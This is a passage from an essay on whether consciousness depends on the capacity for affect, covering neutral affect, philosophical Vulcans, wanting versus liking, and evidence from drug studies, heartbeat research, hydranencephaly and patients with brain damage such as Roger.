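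Jacobson treats part of this question as empirical, namely whether the brain actively encodes zero valence or the system that handles valence is "silent". But even if researchers found a code for zero valence in human brains, they would have found it in creatures that can feel good and bad.

She also notes that, if the micro-valence researchers are right, an exactly neutral experience would be an extremely unlikely coincidence, like a randomly thrown dart landing exactly on a line. This may be true of the brain's underlying evaluation, but a feeling needn't track every small change in it. For example, skin can feel neither warm nor cool across a range of temperatures.

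### Feeling nothing in particular

Chalmers thinks that anyone who accepts positive and negative affect will find it hard to deny a neutral point between them, and he adds that standard scientific models include one. But many psychologists have denied that neutral states exist, or thought them rare. One wrote that "there is no such thing as an affectless mind".

Gasper, Spencer and Hu (2019) quote that remark in *Does Neutral Affect Exist?* and dispute it. They argue that researchers have missed neutral affect partly because they infer it from low scores for other feelings. They instead define it as feeling indifferent or "nothing in particular" and measure it separately. In three experiments on social rejection, people rated how much they felt "so-so", "meh", indifferent and the like, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). In the control conditions, neutral affect averaged 3.50, 3.02 and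 3.05, compared with 2.69, 3.31 and 3.31 for positive affect. Neutral affect was higher in the first experiment, and the difference was not statistically significant in the other two.

Neutral affect also seems to differ from numbness. Rejection made people feel more numb (by about a third of a standard deviation) and more shocked (by 0.8 standard deviations), but it barely changed how neutral they felt (by 0.06).

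In another study, people looked at photographs and then did either a demanding or an easy mental task. Among those who had seen neutral photographs, people who did the demanding task reported less neutral affect than those who did the easy one. Gasper and colleagues conclude that feeling neutral is itself a feeling that takes up mental capacity, since an absence of feeling couldn't become weaker. The demanding task may instead have slightly annoyed people, so that they felt something in particular.

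These results make it hard to maintain that people always feel distinctly good or bad. But Gasper and colleagues also hold that neutral affect can occur alongside happiness. They describe a parent who has no preference about going to the park but is glad that their child wants company. So a person who scores high for "meh" may still have felt something pleasant. And if neutral affect is a kind of affect, as they argue, it isn't an example of experience without affect, and it fits Jacobson's zero better than Barlassina's absence.

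Self-reports also depend on culture. When researchers asked students four times a day whether they had felt an emotion in the past three hours, American students answered no 7.5% of the time, Japanese students living in America 6.67%, and Japanese students in Japan 22%. Students in Japan may have more stretches without emotion, or they may just be more willing to report them.

It is also unclear what people should look for when they check whether an experience is neutral. Pleasant states have no obvious quality in common, and neither do unpleasant ones. A headache, a paper cut and a cracked elbow all feel bad, but they feel very different from one another, and the pleasure of a flower's scent isn't much like the pleasure of good news. Barlassina summarises some of Peter Carruthers's reasons for thinking that valence may be the same thing in every case despite appearances. A single brain network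 responds to pleasures as different as sex and money, and paracetamol reduces the distress of both social and physical pain. People can also weigh a good meal against an interesting book, which would be easier if the brain valued both on a common scale.

Carruthers may be right, but a common currency in the brain needn't be easy to notice in experience. People know what to look for when checking whether a picture contains any red, but not when checking whether the sight of a pen contains any pleasantness. The fact that the sight seems neutral is therefore only moderate evidence that it is. Defenders of universal valence still face a problem, because if a valence is so faint that people can't detect it even when they try, it's doubtful that it is part of what the experience is like for them.

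### Experiences that matter to someone

Axel Cleeremans and Catherine Tallon-Baudry make a different claim, that experience has value for the one who has it. *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, contrasts people with cameras, which register light but don't care what they record. The paper suggests that feelings evolved as private signals of what was good or bad for an organism. Sweetness felt good because sugar supplied scarce energy. People then began to pursue the feeling for its own sake, and now eat sweets that harm them.

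This is a reasonable account of why pleasure and pain matter to people. It doesn't commit Moncoucy and colleagues to the view that all experience has valence, which they describe as still under investigation. An experience can also have value without being pleasant. Someone may get no pleasure from seeing their kitchen wall and still be very unwilling to go blind.

One idea in their paper would support the capacity claim. They propose that a signal in the brain becomes an experience only when it feeds into systems that evaluate it, remember it and use it to control behaviour. If evaluation always involved feeling good or bad, no creature could be conscious without affect. But they concede that unconscious systems could in principle do all of this, so they still need a reason to think the evaluation must be felt.

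### Philosophical Vulcans

Even if some human experiences are neutral, they may depend on the capacity for affect, which philosophical Vulcans lack. Chalmers takes the name from *Star Trek*, where Vulcans have emotions but learn to control them. His Vulcans see, think and act without any emotions. They wouldn't eat good food for enjoyment or show anger, but they might work to advance science or help those around them because they judge these things important.

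Other philosophers had imagined similar beings. In 1994 Galen Strawson described the Aldebaranians, who have sensations, beliefs and thoughts but no affect, yet move about as if pursuing goals. He used them to ask how desire relates to affect. In 1999 Carruthers described Phenumb, who has no feelings connected with his desires but does experience pain. This makes him only a partial Vulcan, so a defender of the capacity claim could accept that he is possible.

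In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies disagrees with Chalmers about how much Vulcans matter but sees no incoherence in the idea of a Vulcan. He warns, though, that people who try to imagine a creature without any affect may fail. An injured motorcyclist under a powerful anaesthetic might feel no bodily sensations and still be pleased to have survived. Similarly, anyone who pictures a Vulcan scientist as quietly satisfied with an experiment is picturing a creature with affect.

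Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, considers the objection that sophisticated thinking always comes with some feeling, such as effort or curiosity. He agrees that human thinking is full of such feelings. But to rule out Vulcans, the objector would have to show that thought and feeling are connected in every possible thinker. He thinks this would be hard to show, partly because people readily talk about preferences that aren't conscious.

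Vulcans may still be impossible. Before anyone knew what water was made of, a person could have described water without hydrogen and not contradicted themselves, but no such water could exist. If the source claim is true, Vulcans may be like that. The description would make sense, but removing the processes that generate affect would also remove whatever makes sight and thought conscious. The thought experiment still suggests that the capacity claim isn't true merely by definition, so its defenders need evidence about how consciousness works. The nearest real cases are people with greatly reduced affect, though Chalmers knows of nobody who lacks it completely.

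### Wanting and liking

Some philosophers doubt that a creature without affect would ever do anything. Kant suggested that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know about objects "without being moved by them". Chalmers replies that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. He also cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who distinguishes wanting (being motivated to get something) from liking (enjoying it). According to Chalmers, neuroscientists argue that the two depend on different brain systems and that either can occur without the other.

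Barlassina cites rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation. These rats still make the facial expressions that go with enjoying salt, but they refuse any solution that contains more than 0.2% salt. They appear to like it without wanting it. A Vulcan would have to want without liking, so the rats show that liking and wanting can separate, but not in the direction Chalmers needs. Barlassina's other examples are closer to the Vulcan case. The commands a typist sends to their fingers have nothing to do with how good or bad the typist feels. Barlassina also thinks that hunger can move a person to eat without being pleasant or unpleasant.

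Chalmers infers from this that a creature with no capacity for affect could still have motivation. The inference is plausible but not secure. A smoker may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy, but they might never have started craving them if the early ones hadn't felt good. Moncoucy and colleagues regard pleasure as a primary source of information about which goals are worth pursuing. A Vulcan would have to get its goals another way, perhaps from innate drives or judgments about what is important. Nothing obviously prevents that, but the evidence about wanting and liking comes from animals that have both.

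Smithies raises a different objection, that a Vulcan's motives wouldn't amount to desires. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on any radio he sees. The man doesn't want music or news, and turning the radios on gives him no pleasure or relief. According to Smithies, wanting something for its own sake always gives a person some reason to pursue it. This man has no reason to turn on radios, so he doesn't want to, even though something moves him to do it. He lacks any tendency to feel attracted to the idea. Vulcans lack this tendency too, so they have no desires either.

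Chalmers thinks the man does want to turn on radios and has at least a weak reason to do so. In any case, he says, Vulcans differ from the man because they believe their goals are worthwhile. Smithies replies that such a belief can't supply a reason by itself, because an unjustified belief supplies none and a justified one only passes on the reasons behind it. Chalmers points out that the same argument would threaten mathematical beliefs, where most philosophers accept that justification can start with something like an intuition.

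Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument, at least on whether Vulcans could act for reasons. But the capacity claim doesn't depend on who is right. Even if Smithies is right that a creature without affect would have no desires, it might still see. He himself imagines such a creature, the Blob, which drifts along the sea floor having sensations, perceptions and thoughts, but doesn't care whether it sees something red, or even whether it continues to exist. The philosopher Andrew Lee imagines a simpler creature, whose only experience is of slight brightness. These creatures are a better test of the capacity claim than Vulcans, because no theory of desire or action can rule them out.

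### Would Vulcans matter morally?

Philosophers mostly discuss Vulcans to ask whether they have moral status, or matter for their own sake. Chalmers thinks it would be wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one human, and "monstrous" to kill one to save an hour's drive. He also considers people whose pleasures and pains are very faint. If these people matter as much as anyone else, it's hard to see how losing the last trace of affect could make an enormous difference to how much they matter.

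Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to save time, although a rainforest doesn't matter for its own sake. In his view, nothing can be good or bad for a creature that can't feel positively or negatively about anything, so neither Vulcans nor the Blob have moral status. Luke Roelofs proposes a position in between, that having any conscious state that can motivate a creature is enough for moral status. This would include Vulcans, if their motives are conscious, but not the Blob.

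Shepherd is drawn to both sides and sees a further problem for Chalmers. If Vulcans matter because of their intelligence and goals, an unconscious being with the same intelligence and goals might matter too. Chalmers doesn't rule this out.

If the capacity claim is true, there are no Vulcans or Blobs, and a rule that protects all conscious beings would protect the same beings as a rule that protects all beings with affect. This would change little for animals, since Chalmers already thinks any conscious animal very probably feels pain. He expects harder cases among artificial systems, which might be able to see or think consciously before they can feel.

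## How could the dependence be tested in people?

If philosophical Vulcans are impossible in the way that water without hydrogen is, we can't discover that by imagining them. Researchers have to study how consciousness works in real creatures, and people are the obvious place to start because they can say what they see and feel. The four dependence claims make different predictions, so a result that refutes one may not refute the others.

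| Claim | What would count against it | What would merely fail to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal-valence claim | One conscious experience that was neither pleasant nor unpleasant | A study in which the valence of objects made no difference to how similar they looked |
| Capacity claim | A conscious person who was unable to feel good or bad about anything | A conscious person who felt very little |
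| Source claim | Conscious sight or thought in someone whose affect-generating brain processes had stopped | A drug that changed people's moods but not their sight |
| Origin claim | An animal or infant that saw consciously before its species, or the infant itself, could feel | Evidence that the brain's visual and emotional circuits are equally old |

Testing the source claim requires knowing what the brain is doing. Suppose a person could see but never felt anything. A defender of the source claim could say that the processes behind affect were still running without producing feelings. Solms and colleagues accept that some affective functions needn't involve consciousness. But a defender who gave this reply would keep the source claim only by giving up the capacity claim. Experiments on adults tell us little about the origin claim, since an adult who sees without feeling may have had feelings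 as a baby.

### What a dissociation can show

Neuropsychologists often test whether one ability depends on another by looking for people who have the first without the second, a pattern they call a dissociation. If affect is necessary for consciousness, nobody can be conscious without the capacity for affect, so a single clear case of a conscious person who lacks that capacity would refute the claim.

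The opposite dissociation is much less informative. A person with toothache in a dark, silent room has affect without sight or hearing, which shows that pain doesn't depend on seeing, but not that seeing depends on pain.

If feeling and seeing stop at the same time, it doesn't follow that seeing depends on feeling. A person under general anaesthesia neither feels nor sees, but the anaesthetic may have removed something that both need. The most likely candidate is arousal, meaning here how awake and responsive the brain is.

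Drug studies suggest that this is a serious possibility. In *Noradrenaline Modulates Visual Perception and Late Visually Evoked Activity*, Gelbard-Sagiv, Magidov and colleagues gave healthy volunteers clonidine, which lowers the activity of the arousal chemical noradrenaline, or reboxetine, which raises it. The visibility of stimuli rose and fell with noradrenaline activity. The drugs changed volunteers' sensitivity (how well they could tell a stimulus from a blank screen) but not their criterion (how readily they said yes). Reboxetine is also an antidepressant. If it made people both happier and better at seeing, researchers couldn't conclude that happiness had improved their sight, because the change in noradrenaline could have done so directly.

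Karampela, Fontan and colleagues (2026, *Noradrenergic activity as a key target in modulating consciousness*) sedated 25 people with dexmedetomidine, which reduces noradrenaline, and deprived 31 others of a night's sleep. Participants had to locate a grey disc shown to one eye, which the researchers could hide from awareness by showing a changing pattern to the other. Both treatments altered the brain's response to discs that people saw clearly, and neither had a detectable effect on its response to hidden ones. This shows that a change in arousal can affect the processing of what people consciously see in particular. But the two treatments shifted the response in opposite directions, so the results can't be explained simply as less arousal producing less consciousness.

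Solms and colleagues may not accept that arousal is a separate cause. They write that affect seems to coincide with what is traditionally called the waking state, although it also occurs in dreams. If being awake is the same thing as having affect, anything that switches off wakefulness switches off affect too. But then the claim that consciousness depends on affect means little more than that people have to be awake or dreaming to be conscious, which almost everyone accepts. To test anything more controversial, researchers would have to change how good or bad people feel while keeping them equally awake.

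### Measuring awareness without measuring emotion

Researchers usually find out what people feel by asking them, and people can report a feeling only if they are conscious of it. Every feeling recorded this way will therefore be conscious, whether or not consciousness depends on affect.

The problem is worse with patients, infants and animals who can't speak. Observers often take a smile, a cry or a flinch as the sign that someone is conscious. If they count a patient as conscious only when the patient responds emotionally, they will find that every conscious patient has affect. Their method guarantees this result, because it would classify a conscious patient without affect as unconscious.

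Emotional responses aren't a safe sign of consciousness. *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness* (2025) provides evidence, from new experiments and a reanalysis of older data, that people can process the affective meaning of a stimulus that appears too briefly for them to see. A reaction to something pleasant or threatening therefore needn't mean that the person is aware of it, though this doesn't show that people have unconscious feelings.

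A better test would show people something dull, such as a striped patch (a "grating"), and ask two questions. The first has a right answer, such as which way the stripes lean, and people have to guess if they don't know. The second is how clearly they saw the patch. Leupin and Britz (2025) used this design in *Pre-stimulus Microstates and Bodily Signals Independently Influence Perceptual Awareness*. Their 29 participants got the direction right 85.3% of the time, but said they saw the grating in only about half of those trials. The researchers compared correct trials with and without awareness so that they could study awareness without confusing it with accuracy.

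Both questions are necessary because people's accuracy can differ from what their reported awareness would suggest. In *Neural electrophysiological correlates of detection and identification awareness*, people who said they could identify a grating were right about its direction 97% of the time, and those who said they couldn't were still right 72% of the time. With fainter gratings, people who were aware of seeing something were right about the direction only 53% of the time, which is close to guessing.

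A Vulcan could answer both questions if something motivated it to take part. Betting, another common measure of awareness, is less suitable. Some researchers ask people to bet on their answers, assuming that those who saw the stimulus will bet more. But someone who doesn't enjoy winning or mind losing might bet carelessly, and so appear not to have seen a stimulus that they did see.

In people who can't answer questions, researchers can assess consciousness with the Perturbational Complexity Index, which measures how complex the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. The patient doesn't have to perform a task or respond emotionally. In *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, Boly (2026) describes the index as moving toward clinical use. But researchers have to check any such index against people who can say whether they were conscious, and practically all of those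 people have affect. If someone without affect scored high, a defender of the capacity claim could reply that the index had never been shown to work for such a person.

### Heartbeats and faint images

Solms, Damasio and Seth all argue that consciousness is based on how the brain monitors and regulates the body. If they are right, the brain's response to the body might affect whether people consciously see something, even something with no emotional significance.

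In 2014 Hyeong-Dong Park, Catherine Tallon-Baudry and others tested this on 17 people. They used gratings so faint that participants saw them on only some trials, although the contrast stayed the same. After each trial, participants said whether a grating had been present. The researchers also measured the heartbeat-evoked response, which is the brain's magnetic activity following each heartbeat.

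People were more likely to see the grating when their heartbeat-evoked response was larger just before it appeared (discussed in Tallon-Baudry, Campana and colleagues, 2017, *The neural monitoring of visceral inputs, rather than attention*). The size of the response accounted for 5 to 10 percentage points in the detection rate and an 8% increase in sensitivity. Directing people's attention to the right part of the screen had a similar effect in earlier experiments, changing detection by 9 points. People reported a grating on only 2.6% of the trials without one, so they weren't just guessing. General arousal doesn't seem to explain the result, since heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and pupil size were similar before hits and misses.

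The evidence is correlational, as Tallon-Baudry and colleagues acknowledge, and something else may influence both the heartbeat-evoked response and sight. Brain activity that builds up while someone waits for a stimulus can also look like a response to the heartbeat. *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures* (Steinfath, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) addresses false effects. One check is to repeat the analysis with made-up heartbeat times. If the effect is still there, the heartbeat didn't cause it.

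Later experiments haven't found a consistent pattern. In *Heart–brain interactions shape somatosensory perception and evoked potentials*, Al, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2020) gave 37 people weak electrical pulses to a finger, of which they detected 51%. A larger heartbeat-evoked response went with *fewer* detections. Sensitivity didn't change, but people became more reluctant to say they had felt anything. Al and colleagues suggest that attention had shifted from the outside world to the body. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues had rejected this explanation for their own results, because attention to the body should have made people miss more gratings, not fewer.

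In *Neural and Cardiac Contributions to Perceptual Suppression During Cycling*, Bhonsle and Wilke (2025) showed thirty people a red disc that sometimes vanished from awareness when moving dots appeared around it. While they pedalled an exercise bike, the disc vanished less often and their heartbeat-evoked responses were smaller, but the change in the responses didn't predict whether they saw the disc. Neither this experiment nor the one on touch repeated the 2014 design, so they don't refute the 2014 result. But if the brain's response to the heart were a general condition for conscious perception, it should work in roughly the same way for a grating, a disc and a tap on the finger.

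It also isn't clear that the heartbeat-evoked response has much to do with affect. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers interrupted people whose minds were wandering and asked about their latest thought. The response varied with how much the thought was about the person having it, but not with how emotional it was. In *Neural sensitivity to the heartbeat is modulated by fluctuations in affective arousal*, however, Braun, Shareef-Trudeau and colleagues (2025) found that the response varied with how aroused people felt among 51 adults who let their minds wander. This finding concerns arousal, not valence. According to the review *I sync, therefore I am*, the response also increases when people pay attention to their bodies.

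Tallon-Baudry and colleagues don't interpret their results in terms of affect. They think that signals from the heart and gut help the brain represent the organism as a single thing, which gives experience its first-person perspective, and that the signals can do this without being felt. If so, this perspective depends on the body but not on affect, and a Vulcan with a heart and a gut could have it.

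Even if affect reliably changed how well people detect things, that wouldn't show that consciousness depends on affect. Glasses often improve people's detection of faint things by much more than 10 percentage points, but people are still conscious without them.

### Blunting affect with drugs

A more direct test would be to reduce people's affect and see whether they become less aware of things unrelated to emotion. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common type of antidepressant, are a plausible way to do this, because many people who take them say their emotions feel blunted.

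SSRIs seem to have some of this effect on healthy people too. The review *SSRIs* describes a trial in which 32 volunteers took 20 mg of escitalopram and 34 took a placebo for more than three weeks. Those on escitalopram were less sensitive to reinforcement in two learning tasks. According to *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, short courses of SSRIs can also weaken the brain's responses to rewarding and unpleasant stimuli. These are signs of blunted affect, but they don't measure whether people see less.

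The closest experiment to the right one used a different drug, cabergoline, which acts on dopamine receptors. Boonstra, van Schouwenburg and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious perception and the modulatory role of dopamine*, gave people 1.5 mg of it in one session and a placebo in another. Thirty people enrolled and 25 completed the experiment. In one task, a digit appeared for a hundredth of a second before a pattern of letters masked it, and people said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5. In another, they looked for two digits in a rapid stream of letters and symbols, where people often miss the second digit if it comes soon after the first.

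Cabergoline had no detectable effect on either task. For the masked digits, the data were about 33 times as likely if the drug made no difference to how people coped with shorter delays before the mask. This is good evidence about that drug and task, but a weak test of affect. Cabergoline made people feel less calm and less alert than the placebo did, but it didn't change how contented they were. Boonstra and colleagues were testing whether dopamine helps information reach consciousness, so they had no particular reason to want a drug that blunts feelings.

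No one seems to have done the decisive study. Researchers would need to give volunteers an affect-blunting drug or a placebo, then check that both groups were equally alert and that the drug had worked, for example by asking how pleasant a favourite food was and how unpleasant a hot probe was. The volunteers would then look at faint gratings, guess which way the stripes leaned and say how clearly they saw them. A drug that acts on serotonin may also affect vision directly, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with a drug that blunts affect in some other way.

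If both drugs made people see less as they felt less, without reducing alertness, the source claim would become considerably more plausible. If their sight didn't change, its defenders could reply that even weak activity in the processes that generate affect may be enough to sustain consciousness. A drug that only weakens affect can't rule this out. It can't refute the capacity claim either, since people on the drug can still feel something. For either purpose, researchers would need people who had lost affect altogether, and the closest known cases are patients with certain kinds of brain damage or a severe loss of feeling.

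### How much should one report count?

Suppose one of these patients seems to have no capacity for affect and says that they see the room just as they used to. We can use Bayes's theorem to calculate how much this should reduce confidence in the capacity claim. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the person starts with a credence of 0.5 in the capacity claim. They think a credible report of seeing without feeling would have a probability of 0.2 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false. The first number isn't zero because the patient could have faint feelings that neither they nor their doctors have noticed. After hearing the report, the person's credence should be:

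(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25

Now suppose they learn that the interviewer asked leading questions, and they think there is a 50% chance that the questions produced the report. If the questions did produce it, its probability was 0.4 whether or not the capacity claim is true. The overall probability of the report is then 0.3 if the claim is true (halfway between 0.2 and 0.4) and 0.5 if it is false (halfway between 0.6 and 0.4). Their new credence in the claim is 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.25), or about 0.38. If they were certain that the questions had produced the report, their credence would go back to 0.5.

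A second report as good as the first would lower the credence from 0.25 to 0.1, but only if the two were independent. If both patients had faint feelings that the same questionnaire missed, the second report would add very little.

Failing to find such a patient can also be evidence for the capacity claim. With the original numbers, the probability of getting no report is 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, so a failed search should raise credence in the claim from 0.5 to about 0.67. This assumes that the researchers would have recognised such a patient. If they took emotional responses as the sign of consciousness, they would have found nobody whether or not the claim was true, and the credence should stay at 0.5.

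## What does brain damage show?

Researchers can't ethically destroy a person's capacity for affect to find out whether the person would also lose their sight. But infections, strokes and operations sometimes destroy parts of the brain that scientists have linked to feeling or consciousness. Defenders of the source claim rely on two groups of these cases. In the first, people and animals lack much of their cortex but still seem to feel. In the second, damage to the upper brainstem leaves them in a coma, or awake but emotionally blank.

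The first group can show at most that affect survives large losses of cortex. Solms's claim that the brainstem generates affect requires this, but sight and thought might still be conscious without affect. Only the brainstem cases could show that consciousness depends on affect, and they may show only that all experience needs arousal.

### Children with hydranencephaly

A child with hydranencephaly is born with almost no cerebral hemispheres, and fluid fills the space where they would have been. The midbrain is usually undamaged, according to the review *Hydranencephaly* (2014). One cause is a stroke before birth. Many of these children die young, but with good care some live for years or even decades.

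Doctors have routinely classified children born without a cerebral cortex as vegetative, meaning that they sleep and wake but aren't aware of anything. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues assessed four of these children and concluded that all were conscious. Andersson (2020), in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, notes that nobody had previously documented what such children could do at home. With their families around them, the children interacted socially and seemed capable of joy and suffering.

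Merker joined an internet group for the children's parents and carers and read more than 26,000 of their emails. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and recorded four hours of video. The children were between ten months and five years old. They smiled and laughed when pleased, and cried or arched their backs when upset. A familiar adult could lead them from smiling to giggling to great excitement. They preferred certain toys and tunes, and some had learned to turn on a favourite toy with a switch.

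Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, later surveyed the children's main caregivers. They know the children much better than a visiting doctor does, but they have strong reasons to hope the children are aware of them. Families who join a support group may also tend to have more responsive children.

Merker gives particular weight to the children's absence seizures, in which a person briefly goes blank. One parent described a child in this state as "off talking with the angels", and parents can easily tell when the child is back. In other people, absence seizures interrupt consciousness, so Merker infers that these children are conscious between seizures. But the parents see only that the child stops responding and then starts again, which could also happen in a child who was never conscious.

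In a commentary published with Merker's paper, the neuroscientists Susanne Watkins and Geraint Rees object that it is unclear how much cortex the children had. Some usually remains. Merker replies that it is often visual cortex and rarely auditory cortex, yet the children generally hear better than they see. This is good evidence that their hearing doesn't depend on leftover cortex, but weaker evidence that their laughter doesn't, because the surviving tissue can include parts of the frontal lobes near the midline. Merker also describes a girl whom the neurologist Gamper studied in the 1920s. She smiled, although an autopsy found no brain tissue above the thalamus, the relay station beneath the cortex. Leftover cortex can't explain her smile, but a smile is weaker evidence of pleasure than a long game with a parent.

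Watkins and Rees also argue that nearly any animal with a central nervous system responds to its surroundings, and that the children's behaviour could be reflexive or unconscious. They regard a verbal or manual report as the main evidence that someone is conscious of something. Merker answers that reports can mislead too. He cites GY, a man with blindsight, who responded to things in a part of his visual field where damage to his visual cortex had apparently left him blind. For years GY said that he was aware of "something" there but that it wasn't like seeing. When researchers asked him to match it to images in the healthy part of his visual field, it turned out to be distinctly visual. But researchers found this mistake by asking GY a better question, which they can't do with these children.

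According to Closer To Truth, Seth thinks that attributing consciousness to the children is as much of a leap as denying it. The neuroscientist Heather Berlin similarly objects that Solms assumes what he needs to show when he takes emotional behaviour without a cortex to involve feeling. Solms replies that neurologists ordinarily infer consciousness from responsiveness, so the burden of proof is on those who deny that someone who is awake, emotional and capable of initiative is conscious. He adds that stimulating certain brainstem structures evokes emotional displays, and destroying those structures abolishes them. Since the same structures produce feelings in people who can report them, he thinks it more reasonable to assume that the displays are felt.

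Solms's reply makes it plausible that the children feel something, but people have learned to read laughter as a sign of pleasure from others who have a cortex. The two sides disagree about whether it is still a reliable sign without one. A plausible case may be enough for deciding how to treat a child. Merker reports that parents who ask for pain relief during an invasive procedure often surprise medical staff, even when the child is crying.

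Even if the children are conscious, they may not be examples of affect on its own. Solms thinks they have feelings without the perceptions that would tell them what the feelings are about. But if a child's laughter at a favourite tune is evidence of pleasure, it also seems to be evidence of hearing. Merker suggests that a brainstem could support a crude kind of sight, in which things appear only as points of movement against a featureless background. If he is right, these children have simple perceptions as well as feelings, so their cases give no special support to the origin claim, that feelings came first.

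### Animals without a cortex

Animal experiments avoid the doubts about leftover tissue, because surgeons can remove the whole cortex and check afterwards that it is gone. Merker reports that a casual observer wouldn't notice anything wrong with a rat that had recovered from this operation. Such rats groom, play, swim, defend themselves and mate. Females that lose their cortex soon after birth can grow up to raise pups. In one experiment, a rat could still learn to avoid something unpleasant after losing everything above the thalamus and its neighbouring structures.

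Rats without a cortex can even do better than normal rats on one difficult task, in which an animal has to shuttle between two halves of a box as each becomes dangerous in turn. Normal rats tend to freeze. *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage*, which Panksepp co-wrote, reports that rats without a cortex shuttle readily, probably because they are generally overactive and not because they understand the task. The other observations therefore call for caution, since a rat's success at avoiding danger isn't good evidence that it feels afraid if it can succeed by moving around a lot.

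As with the children, perception survives along with emotional behaviour. Cats that lose their cortex in infancy can find their way by sight and touch, and can learn to use a visual pattern to choose the correct arm of a maze. Solms would say that this sight is unconscious, as he thinks blindsight is, but that feelings cannot be unconscious. But in both cases we observe only the cat's behaviour, so anyone who accepts that it can steer by sight without consciously seeing needs a reason to deny that it can flee without feeling afraid.

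Age also makes a large difference. An adult who lost the whole cortex would typically become vegetative, while children who never had one may play and laugh. Merker argues that sudden damage to an adult's cortex also disrupts the brainstem, which has come to rely on the cortex's signals. Alternatively, a young brain may be able to reorganise itself so that the brainstem takes on work it wouldn't otherwise do. If so, these animals and children would show what a brainstem can learn to do without a cortex, but not what it does in a person whose cortex is intact.

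Panksepp and his co-authors suspect that even vegetative adults have some feelings. They discuss Terri Schiavo, an American woman who died of dehydration after a legal dispute led to the withdrawal of artificial feeding. The brain's mechanisms for thirst usually survive in vegetative patients, and they worry that she may have felt intense thirst without being able to think about it. They also describe a brain-imaging study in which researchers stimulated a nerve in vegetative patients strongly enough to hurt a healthy person. The midbrain, the thalamus and the part of the cortex that first receives touch signals all responded, but the association areas, which process such signals further, didn't. Panksepp could take this result as a sign that the patients felt pain, while a workspace theorist could take it as a sign that they didn't.

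### Patient B and Roger

Adults who lose only part of their cortex can describe what they feel. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper reported on 750 operations for epilepsy, in which surgeons removed pieces of cortex under local anaesthetic while talking to the patient. The patients remained conscious even when the pieces were large. But no patient lost the whole cortex, so the operations can't show that a person could be conscious without a cortex.

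Other cases involve damage to regions that scientists have proposed as the source of feeling or self-awareness. Some researchers have argued that all emotional awareness depends on one such region, the insula, a fold of cortex that receives signals from inside the body. In 2013 Antonio Damasio and others described Patient B, who had lost the insula on both sides of the brain to viral encephalitis, a brain inflammation. According to Closer To Truth, Patient B reported and displayed the full range of bodily and emotional feelings over 27 years of study, and had a sense of self.

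Solms has a similar patient of his own, Patient W, who lost both prefrontal lobes in adolescence. Decades later, Patient W was fully responsive, said he was aware of his own thoughts and could perform a task that required mental imagery. Some theories hold that people need the prefrontal cortex to be aware of their own mental states, but Solms concludes from this case that the prefrontal lobes don't generate the conscious subject. The case doesn't help show that affect generates it, because many theories of consciousness allow that the lobes are unnecessary.

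The most thoroughly tested patient is Roger, who caught the same kind of encephalitis at 28. It destroyed about 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate (a region of the inner frontal lobes that becomes active during pain) and all of his amygdala. He also lost his senses of taste and smell and could form almost no new memories, but his intelligence and language were normal. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) found that he could recognise himself and tell which actions were his own.

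*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) tested whether pain still felt bad to Roger. The researchers reasoned that if the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala were necessary for the emotional side of pain, he should have little or none of it. On four separate days, he put a hand into warm water at 33 °C, then into circulating water at 0 °C for as long as he could bear. The researchers tested each hand twice. A curtain hid the water from him, and nobody told him whether to expect warm or cold water.

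Roger rated his pain continuously by moving a slider. In two trials he rated how strong it was, and in the other two how unpleasant it was. The researchers explained the difference by comparing pain to a radio, which can be loud without being disturbing. They repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because of his amnesia. He seemed to understand the difference. In an interview, he gave the example of pricking his finger for a diabetes test, which hurt but didn't bother him much because he had to do it.

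In the warm water he reported almost no pain and always kept his hand in until the three-minute limit. In the cold water he lasted 151, 107, 54 and 37 seconds, an average of 87 seconds. A comparison group of 29 healthy men averaged 185 seconds. He rated the pain at the maximum of 10 in three cold-water trials and 8.7 in the fourth. He called the cold "extremely unpleasant" and on the third day shouted that he wanted his hand out. His face showed pain about 36% of the time in the cold water and never in the warm, and his heart rate rose only in the cold.

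These results leave little doubt that Roger felt pain and disliked it. It's less clear that he felt more pain than other people. The healthy men lasted anywhere from 25 seconds to the five-minute limit, so Roger's average of 87 seconds isn't unusual. They were also younger, with an average age of 29, while Roger was 55. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the missing regions normally help people control their response to pain. If so, Roger may have been quicker to shout and pull his hand out even if the water hurt him no more than the others.

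His brain had also had 27 years to adapt. Feinstein and colleagues guess that other regions took over making pain feel bad, because that feeling is so important for survival. They point out that even if so, the destroyed regions would not be necessary, since a brain without them can produce the feeling. They tried to identify the regions responsible by scanning Roger during painful stimulation, but he couldn't keep still enough.

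Roger still had most of his cortex, including the areas that first process touch, and his brainstem and thalamus were largely intact, so he isn't a case of affect without cortex. His pain counts against theories that place all feeling in the insula. Solms would expect it, but a theorist who places feeling elsewhere in the cortex could accept it too.

If Roger had lost all affect but could still recognise himself and hold a conversation, he would have been something like a philosophical Vulcan, and his case would have been strong evidence against the capacity claim. Because his affect survived, the case doesn't show whether his other experiences needed it.

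### Coma and the brainstem

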